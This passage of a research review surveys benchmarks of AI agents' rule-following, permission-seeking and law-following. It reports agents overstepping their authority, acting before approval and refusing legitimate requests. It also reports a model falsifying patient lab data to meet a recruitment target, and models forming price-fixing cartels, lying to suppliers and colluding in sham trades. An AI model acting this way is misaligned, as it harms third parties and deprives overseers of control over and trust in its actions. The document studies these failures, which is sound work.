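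To use any of these rules, an agent has to judge realistically how confident it should be and act on that judgment. Most tests of this ability use factual questions or predictions, and few involve permission. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju came fairly close to testing permission by asking eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers judged a comment toxic. Each model then chose whether to implement its prediction or pass the case to a person.

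The models had very different thresholds for passing a case on. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and measured the accuracy at which the model passed on half of the cases. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. How often the models passed cases on without being given this figure suggested that they were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case.

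Telling a model how bad an error was compared with asking helped if the model also reasoned. When an error was four times as bad as asking, the correct threshold for acting without asking was 75% confidence. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time when it reasoned minimally and wasn't told this ratio, and 87% of the time when it reasoned more and was told. Training on worked calculations brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to almost 100%, even on a type of decision that was not in its training. But it fell to about 84% when it wasn't given the accuracy figure. The training had mainly taught it the easier part of the problem, which is applying the threshold to a number it is given.

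Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found even less sensitivity to stakes. The models they tested could answer difficult questions or abstain. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the penalty for a wrong one ranged up to 100. At that maximum, a model should answer only if it is over 99% sure, but the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. On the hardest set of questions, applying the right threshold to each model's stated confidence reduced the losses of all ten. All ten still scored below zero, which they could have avoided by never answering, because the correct threshold did not make up for their inflated confidence.

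*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o did abstain more often when it was less confident. The two results are compatible because a model can hesitate more over harder questions and still fail to hesitate more when errors have worse consequences.

Average confidence can also be accurate when individual estimates are poor. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), models gave events an average probability of 49%, and 51% of the events happened. But events rated at 55% to 65% happened only 35% of the time, and those rated at 35% to 45% happened 67% of the time.

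An agent should also notice when it can't apply the threshold because nobody has told it G or L. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained small models to name the missing cost and withhold a decision in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026). The models learned to do this but made worse decisions when they had complete information. Using one model to check for missing costs and another to decide gave the best results for five of the six models. Before this training, the small models often acted against their stated beliefs, though the researchers describe frontier models as fairly coherent.

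### Whether agents ask when they should

Agents ask for permission less often while carrying out tasks than their answers to test questions suggest. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios, such as a request to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, where moving a file to the trash is reasonable but deleting it permanently may need the user's approval. All ten models asked the user less often when they did the tasks with tools than when they judged a proposed action. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging, but in only 4.2% when using tools.

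Some of this drop may be harmless, because the models in the second version did not see the proposed action and could choose a safer one that needed no approval. But this can't explain the whole drop, since they used the proposed tool in 60% to 84% of runs. It is harder to say whether they should have asked, because the reference answers came from three students who often disagreed. When a written rule determined the right choice, the three models Pochampally tested made it at least 97% of the time.

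Agents that ask also seem to overstep less. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues built 286 tasks from real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by posting on a forum they had been asked only to consult. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when they checked with the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't. More reasoning made no overall difference. Asking may not have caused the lower rate, since agents may also be more careful in other ways in the runs where they ask. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, which a busy manager might not do.

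An agent can break a rule while finding out whether an act is allowed. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) describes an agent that has to pay an invoice to a new recipient. Company policy lets it open the recipient's confidential bank record only after someone has verified the recipient. If the agent fetches the policy and the record at the same time, it may correctly refuse the payment, but it has already seen data it had no right to see.

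Zhao and Lin wrote 100 such tasks in pairs, with the same request allowed in one version and forbidden in the other. The best of 11 model configurations handled both versions correctly 59.8% of the time. The two Gemini 4 configurations opened protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden versions. The two GPT-6.2 configurations rarely did so but refused 32% to 45% of legitimate requests. On 12 separate tasks with protected records, four models had success rates between 31% and 86%. When they were told which checks to make, but not the results, all four reached at least 97%. Twelve tasks is a small sample, but the result fits Pochampally's finding about written rules. Models can carry out a check that someone has named but often don't recognize that they need one.

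The order of steps also matters. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancelled a flight, discovered that the replacement the user wanted was unavailable, and only then stopped. The best of 17 models both acted when it should and held back when it should in 59.5% of paired tasks.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a standard that would rule this out. An agent may act on an assumption only if it has seen that the assumption is true, has asked the user and got an answer, or tells the user about the assumption while the act can still be undone. The purchasing agent could assume that an order is cancellable if it had read this in the contract. Otherwise it would have to ask the manager before ordering, because if the assumption were wrong, the order could not be undone afterwards.

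### When nobody answers

If the board has not replied by Friday, the purchasing agent has only its own estimate to go on. At p = 0.15, acting is still worth 25 under the formula. But the unanswered question is now on record and shows that the agent had doubts. If the board therefore doubled the loss to 800, acting would be worth 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 800 = −35. Going ahead after silence also makes asking a formality, because the agent would act unless the board promptly said no.

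One solution is to decide beforehand what silence means. *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025) does this for requests to share someone's data. If that person does not reply, "their silence is a denial." This is sensible for personal data because the person who hasn't replied bears the loss if it is wrongly shared. For a small, reversible purchase, the retailer might prefer to treat silence as approval.

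The software around the model can enforce such a default. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that connect models to tools, describes three options: refuse the request after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait and send one reminder. Four of the five programs it tested wait without limit. This is safe in that the agent never approves its own request, but the manufacturer's offer would still lapse on Friday.

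It is less clear whether agents themselves stop, because most tests supply an answer. Pochampally always replied yes, and Zhang, Li and colleagues' simulated user answered whenever an agent contacted it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a better environment for testing this, in which the user is sometimes asleep or unavailable and does not decide on the agent's requests. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes a worrying incident in which an agent wrote that it would install some software "with your approval" and began installing it in the same turn.

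An outdated approval can mislead an agent as much as silence can. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents whose authority changed during a task, with 36 runs each for most models. Without a notice of the change, a Claude Sonnet model completed the now unauthorised act in 30 runs and a GPT model in 25. With a notice, the Sonnet model never did so and the GPT model did so once. When the agents got no notice but had a tool for checking their status, the Sonnet model used it in 12 runs and overstepped in 22, while the GPT model used it in 34 and overstepped in 2. Notifying agents when their approval is withdrawn is therefore safer than relying on them to check.

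### Services an agent could consult

A compliance board can't answer thousands of questions a day. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose digital services that could. Some would only look up facts. A certificate authority, which now verifies the identity of websites, could also certify that a supplier's agent meets certain legal standards. A state service could confirm that a court order is valid, such as when a supplier claims to hold a judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills. Reputation networks could record how other agents have behaved.

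Questions of judgment would go to a Model Specification Institution, the body of citizens, experts or jurors described earlier. Besides worked examples, it would supply a reward model, a program that scores conduct, for training agents. When a deployed agent asks about a hard case, the institution could refer it to a human jury or to a model that predicts what a jury would decide.

The purchasing agent might ask whether 500 free garments count as a forbidden gift if the order lists them. A useful answer should include a probability and indicate whether the answer came from real jurors or a prediction. The retailer would also need to know what protection the answer gives, because a ruling from a retailers' association might satisfy the compliance board, but a court applying a bribery statute could ignore it.

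Legitimacy is a serious problem for these institutions. Hadfield and her co-authors want democratic procedures, not AI developers, to determine who sits on them, as the law does for juries. But they would also let a trade association set one up and let retailers decide whether to join. Suppliers and customers might then have no say in standards that affect them. If several associations competed for members, retailers could choose the most permissive one, much as clients can shop for a favourable tax opinion. Kolt and colleagues argue that law draws its authority from public and accountable procedures, which rules written by companies lack. They treat compliance with law as a minimum for AI systems. On that view, a private institution could impose further requirements on an agent but could not exempt it from the law.

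Predicted juries are attractive because human juries are expensive. If 12 jurors spend ten minutes on a question and receive $30 an hour, each answer costs $60. At 20,000 questions a day, that is $1.2 million a day. A model could answer them all for a small fraction of this, and human juries could check a random 1% of the answers for $12,000 a day.

But random checks would miss the cases that matter most. Suppose one question in 1,000 involves a new kind of deal, and the model gets all of these wrong. It would give 20 wrong answers a day, and a jury would see one every five days on average, after about 100 errors. The institution should therefore send unfamiliar questions to people first and use predictions mainly for cases that resemble earlier ones.

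Even an accurate prediction can't fully replace a jury. Jurors hear both sides, argue and sometimes change their minds, and a community can revise its norms through their decisions. A model trained on past verdicts would keep applying the old norm until new verdicts contradicted it, and if predictions replaced most juries, there would be few new verdicts. A right of appeal to real jurors would help, provided that both the agent's principal and the people who lose from a decision can use it.

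### Who should carry the risk

The principal, here the retailer, should carry the risk of an agent's wrong guesses. It usually gains when the agent guesses correctly, but in the fabric example much of the loss from a wrong guess falls on families who never dealt with the agent. If the retailer has to compensate them in full, its own L rises from 400 to 10,400, and a calculation based purely on its own interests then gives the right threshold of about 1%. The retailer can also set the agent's limits, pay for advice and buy insurance, while the families can't.

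*Anumati* (2026) notes that under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract formed by an electronic agent binds the person behind it, even if that person didn't know about the contract. This rule protects the other party to the contract but does less for people who never interacted with the agent. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent should govern the agent's effects on them.

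When money can't repair the harm or the principal can't pay, compensation is not enough, and the agent needs a limit that no expected gain can override. It may risk the retailer's money if the retailer has agreed to the odds, but it should ask or refrain when the possible loss is an injury the rule exists to prevent. The limit should not rule out all risk to outsiders, since every order one supplier wins is a loss to another.

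The developer should arguably pay part of the cost too. A small shop can't test whether a model's estimate of 15% should be 30%, but the developer can, and one correction would reach every copy of the model. Sharing the cost would give the developer more reason to look for such errors and still leave the shop reason to write a clear code and answer the agent's questions. A sensible division would charge the developer for errors that recur across many users and the principal for losses that follow from its own instructions, its deadlines or its failure to reply.

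## Keeping or breaking a rule once it is known

An agent can identify the right rule, read it correctly, predict the ruling and still do what the rule forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 9% of the tests even when it had the hidden rule in *NormGym*'s café from the start. Models also make the opposite mistake of defending rules that there is no good reason to obey.

### Why an agent breaks a rule it knows

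Suppose the retailer's code forbids orders from any manufacturer whose fire-safety certificate has expired, and the purchasing agent has a target of cutting costs by 8% this month. The cheapest manufacturer's certificate expired last week. After 60 steps of comparing prices, the agent orders from that manufacturer. It may have forgotten the rule, which it read at the start, or it may have remembered the rule but given the target more weight. It may also have remembered the rule and read the date on the certificate but never connected the two, so it didn't check whether the date had passed.

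Removing the target would not distinguish between these explanations, because the agent would then have less reason to choose that manufacturer. Asking the agent afterwards whether the order broke the code isn't decisive either, because the question itself prompts the agent to compare the order with the rule. Intervening just before the agent places the order is more informative.

| Why the agent ordered | If someone repeats the rule | If someone also points out that it covers this order |
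|---|---|---|
| It lost track of the rule | It stops | It stops |
| It never connected the rule with the order | It often goes ahead | It stops |
| The target outweighed the rule | It goes ahead | It goes ahead, more often if the target matters more |

A reminder might also make the agent act as if someone were watching, and so give the rule more weight. If the agent then followed the rule, researchers could wrongly conclude that it had forgotten the rule before, when it had actually broken it to reach the target. They could test for forgetting by varying the length of the task, since an agent that loses track of rules should break them more often after 60 steps than after five.

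### Using more access than the task allows

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exceed their authority because the extra access looks useful, without anyone tricking them. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record the agent already has is enough to write it. The agent also looks through private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

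The researchers built 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. An agent could exceed its permissions by reading data, using tools, widening the task or continuing after it should have stopped. They tested 13 models, five of which appear here.

| Model | Finished the task | Crossed a limit | Finished without crossing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
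| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that finished more tasks generally crossed more limits. Llama-4-Maverick stayed within its limits mostly because it completed few tasks. Ministral-3-14B had the highest rate of finishing tasks properly, although seven models finished more tasks.

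In 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one of eight models completed the task without crossing a limit, so most tasks didn't force agents to overstep. But the rates don't describe ordinary work, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if agents took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. Half of those runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which probably inflated that model's rate, the highest of all. When a person checked 20 of the finished tasks, the permitted route was workable in only 14.

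Some of the limits were unwritten professional norms, so an agent that searched the manager's mailbox may not have known it was off limits. The results therefore don't separate cases where an agent broke a rule it knew from cases where it didn't recognise the rule.

The timing suggests that forgetting was not the main cause. Agents most often crossed limits on data, mainly between 20% and 50% of the way through a task. They widened or prolonged tasks later, but that is partly to be expected, since an agent can hardly carry on too long near the start. Random lapses don't explain much either, because for the three models with the highest crossing rates, a task that led to a crossing once did so in about 85% of runs. Researchers could test whether these agents misjudged the limits or put usefulness first by stating each limit explicitly and running the tasks again.

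When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B planned in a separate stage before acting, it crossed limits in 8% of runs instead of 61%. But among the runs in which it crossed none, it finished the task in only 23%, down from 94% without the separate stage.

### Breaking a stated constraint to meet a target

A clearer test states the constraint and then gives the agent a reason to break it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 such scenarios. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial may invite only people who meet the medical criteria, but its task requires that at least 50 eligible patients receive invitations each day. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. The other 25 have a lab result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. MiniMax M2.7 noted that these results were too high, decided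 without evidence that they might be data entry errors, and overwrote all 25.

Each scenario had two versions. One demanded the result, and the other only made clear that good things would follow from achieving it. Four models, none of which judged its own runs, counted the runs that contained a deliberate violation. Separately, the researchers asked each model to judge its own runs.

| Model | Runs with a deliberate violation | Violations the model itself later judged unethical |
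|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 80 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 80 (21%) | 14 of 17 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 23 of 80 (29%) | 14 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 of 80 (44%) | 31 of 35 |
| Grok 4.20 | 49 of 78 (63%) | 46 of 49 |

When asked to judge their own conduct, the 11 models that broke a constraint condemned 247 of their 298 violations, or 83%. They could usually tell that the conduct was wrong, so teaching them more ethics would probably not have prevented it. The figure doesn't show that they knew this while acting, because the judging instructions told them what kind of misconduct to look for. It also covers only runs that the other judges had condemned, and a model that condemned everything would score 100%.

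The clinical trial case is better evidence that the agent put its target ahead of the rule. MiniMax M2.7 first applied the limit correctly, then found an excuse to change the data. In other cases, Li and colleagues think the agent failed to recall the relevant norm at all because it was concentrating on the target.

Demanding the result raised the violation rate only modestly. In the pairs where both versions ran properly, agents committed violations in 34% of runs with the demand and 29% of runs without it. Both versions contained a target, so the study doesn't show how often these agents would falsify data without one.

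The setting mattered much more. Agents preparing a journal submission manipulated data in 66.7% of runs, while agents doing nearly the same statistical checks for a grant renewal did so in 4.5%. Testing only on grant renewals would have greatly underestimated how often agents manipulate data for journal submissions.

Newer models were not reliably better. The failure rate rose from 6% for GPT-5.1 to 21% for GPT-5.5, and from 40% for Grok 4.1 to 63% for Grok 4.20. Both increases were too large to attribute to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures, which shows that a low rate is possible, but with only 40 scenarios, its true rate could be as high as about 9%.

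*ManagerBench* (2025) also found that many models consistently chose harmful options when these served an operational goal. In a control version, the harm fell only on objects. A model that refuses the harmful option in both versions is avoiding anything that sounds harmful rather than specifically protecting people.

### Business simulations

In *Business Arena* (2026), models run a business that sells in a simulated marketplace and pay fines if they trade without required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no fines. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650.

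Fable 5 behaved very differently in other simulations. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a vending machine business, it also lied to a supplier about having a lower quote. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes similar conduct by a later model, Claude Opus 5, which reached a record average balance of $11,182 over a simulated year while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

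One possible explanation is that Fable 5 obeys rules that carry a fine and neglects the others. But the simulations differ in too many ways to establish this. For example, an approval requirement is easier to apply than competition law. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the fine within one simulation. An agent that keeps a rule only because of the fine should start breaking the rule once the fine is smaller than the gain from breaking it.

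*CoffeeBench* (2026) shows that a breach can also depend on who else is in the market. GPT-6 Astra ran a coffee roaster with a revenue target and proposed that it and a rival roaster sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 33 times what consumers would pay. Each would record $30,000 in revenue without any cash changing hands. The trades went ahead when GPT-6 Astra also ran the rival. As the rival, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused because the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most runs, but each pairing was run only three times.

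Two GPT-6 Astra agents made the same kind of trade when their target was profit. If the coffee cost each roaster $10 per kg, each would record a profit of $29,700 on its sale and keep the coffee it received in its accounts at $30,000. When GPT-6 Astra faced Claude Sonnet 5.5, it proposed the scheme on the first day, but a tester who counted only completed trades would find nothing wrong with its behavior.

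### Refusing to help people get round bad rules

Making models more reluctant to break any rule would reduce some of these violations, but it would also make them more likely to uphold rules that don't deserve obedience. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models help users get around such rules. In one case, a journalist wants to evade an authoritarian government's censorship.

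The researchers used a language model to generate 1,290 requests for help evading rules. In some, the authority had no right to make the rule. In others, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. A control group of requests involved fair and legitimate rules. Another model screened out cases in which a moderate, impartial person would not immediately see the problem with the rule.

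On average, 18 model versions from seven families helped with 24.6% of the requests about bad rules and 4.2% of the controls. They distinguished between the two but still refused most requests about bad rules. They helped most often, 32.9% of the time, when the authority had no right to make the rule.

The refusal rate includes answers that gave sympathy or suggested a legal challenge without explaining how to evade the rule. A tenant facing a discriminatory housing rule might be better off with advice on challenging it than with help evading it. Some refusals may also have had good grounds. Lazar describes these as cases where helping would do no harm, but the paper's screening flagged 57.4% of the bad-rule cases as needing knowledge that could be dangerous in itself. The screening may have flagged too many. Models still refused in 59.6% of the cases it did not flag, which is stronger evidence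 of a real problem than the overall refusal rate.

The judge found reasoning about whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of the bad-rule cases. More than half of the refusals included such reasoning, which suggests that many models identified the problem and refused anyway. However, the judge found this reasoning more often than human reviewers did, so the true share is probably lower.

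According to Lazar, GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition, Grok helped just as indiscriminately, and Claude and Gemini did better. GPT-5.4 fits this description because its versions helped with only 7.7% to 10.8% of requests about bad rules. Grok 4 is harder to classify. It helped with 58.0% of those requests and 33.5% of the controls, a gap of about 24 percentage points, compared with 20 for the average model. Its main weakness is that it often helps people evade good rules. If 10 of every 100 requests to evade a rule concerned bad rules, Grok 4 would help with about 36 of the 100, and 30 of those would be attempts to evade good rules.

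A model can also judge other people's rules fairly well and still break good rules itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro is from one of the two model families that did best in this study, but it deliberately broke rules in 44% of Li and colleagues' runs.

### Whether an agent should judge a rule's authority

Lazar argues that agents will increasingly apply rules to people, for example in running public services, and can't do so reasonably if they treat every rule as binding. Pattison and colleagues add that people have long shared advice about bad rules on public forums, and that this shared knowledge will stop growing if people instead ask models that refuse to help.

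The reply is that nobody chose the model to make this judgment. Citizens can vote out legislators who pass a bad law, but they have no comparable control over the moral opinions of a model that may advise millions of them.

This reply is weaker than it looks for many of the cases in the study. For example, when a school punishes conduct that it banned only afterwards, a higher rule often overrides the school's, as with the landlords' boycott, so the agent needn't rely on its own morality. The reply is stronger when the rule is legally valid and the only objection is that it is unjust. Even then, it matters whether the agent gives advice or carries out the evasion itself. A user who receives advice can still reconsider and will be held responsible for what happens. There is less chance to reconsider when the agent acts.

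### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that agents should refuse to act illegally for their principals, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves their principal. An effective henchman still obeys some laws to protect its principal's interests, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the operation.

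A henchman, reasoning like Holmes's bad man, would go ahead in the earlier example, where an illegal act was worth 50 on average because inspectors caught only one violation in ten. A law-following agent would only estimate how likely the act is to be illegal, without weighing the gain against the penalty. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it could do this by predicting how a court would rule, as long as it ignores any chance to hide evidence, bribe a judge or obtain a pardon. Li and colleagues similarly recommend training agents to treat legal and ethical requirements as limits on their options rather than as something to weigh against the benefits.

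The case for agents that follow the law for its own sake is strongest in government. Officials may refuse an unlawful order because they fear prison or because they think it is wrong, and a would-be dictator needs many people to cooperate. Replacing officials with agents that follow the law only to keep their principal out of trouble would remove that safeguard. Suing afterwards is a weak substitute, because the law often gives officials immunity. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that a government should have to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it.

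*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) also builds its proposal on the law of agency, which assumes that human agents remain answerable for their own illegal acts. If they were not, a principal could profit from harm by having someone else do it.

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to core criminal, constitutional and tort law, and accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that could prove illegal. Such an agent would not have to enforce a club's absurd dress code, so law-following does not require blind refusal. But law-following offers little help to the journalist if censorship is part of the criminal law. Their argument that law is more legitimate than a developer's morality relies on democratic lawmaking, so it does not support obeying a dictator's decrees.

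Critics have questioned the idea of law-following AI since O'Keefe set it out in *Law-Following AI 1*, a 2022 post. One commenter on the post argued that an AI system that did what people want would already follow any obviously good law, leaving few laws worth adding. This argument assumes that the system serves people in general. A system that serves a single client well may have good reason to break a law that protects others.

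O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, collected further objections:

- People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and legislators may never have intended some rules to apply so strictly.
- Someone has to choose how agents interpret the law. An agent that follows the wording would allow the two nightwear orders of $7,500, while one that follows the purpose would stop them.
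- An agent might learn to treat a person's sex as evidence of criminal intent and refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman.
- Liability might give private firms enough reason to control their agents. Others at the workshop doubted this, because insurance has apparently done little to improve cybersecurity.

Kolt and colleagues raise a different problem: lawmakers wrote existing laws for people. Conduct that is harmless when one person does it may do damage when agents repeat it at speed and scale, and many offences require an intention that courts may be unable to attribute to software. An agent could therefore obey every current law and still cause harm that lawmakers would have forbidden if they had foreseen it.

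Law-following agents could also concentrate power. If one judge's ruling immediately changed the conduct of every such agent, that judge's mistakes would spread much further than they do now. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law that governs these agents to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.
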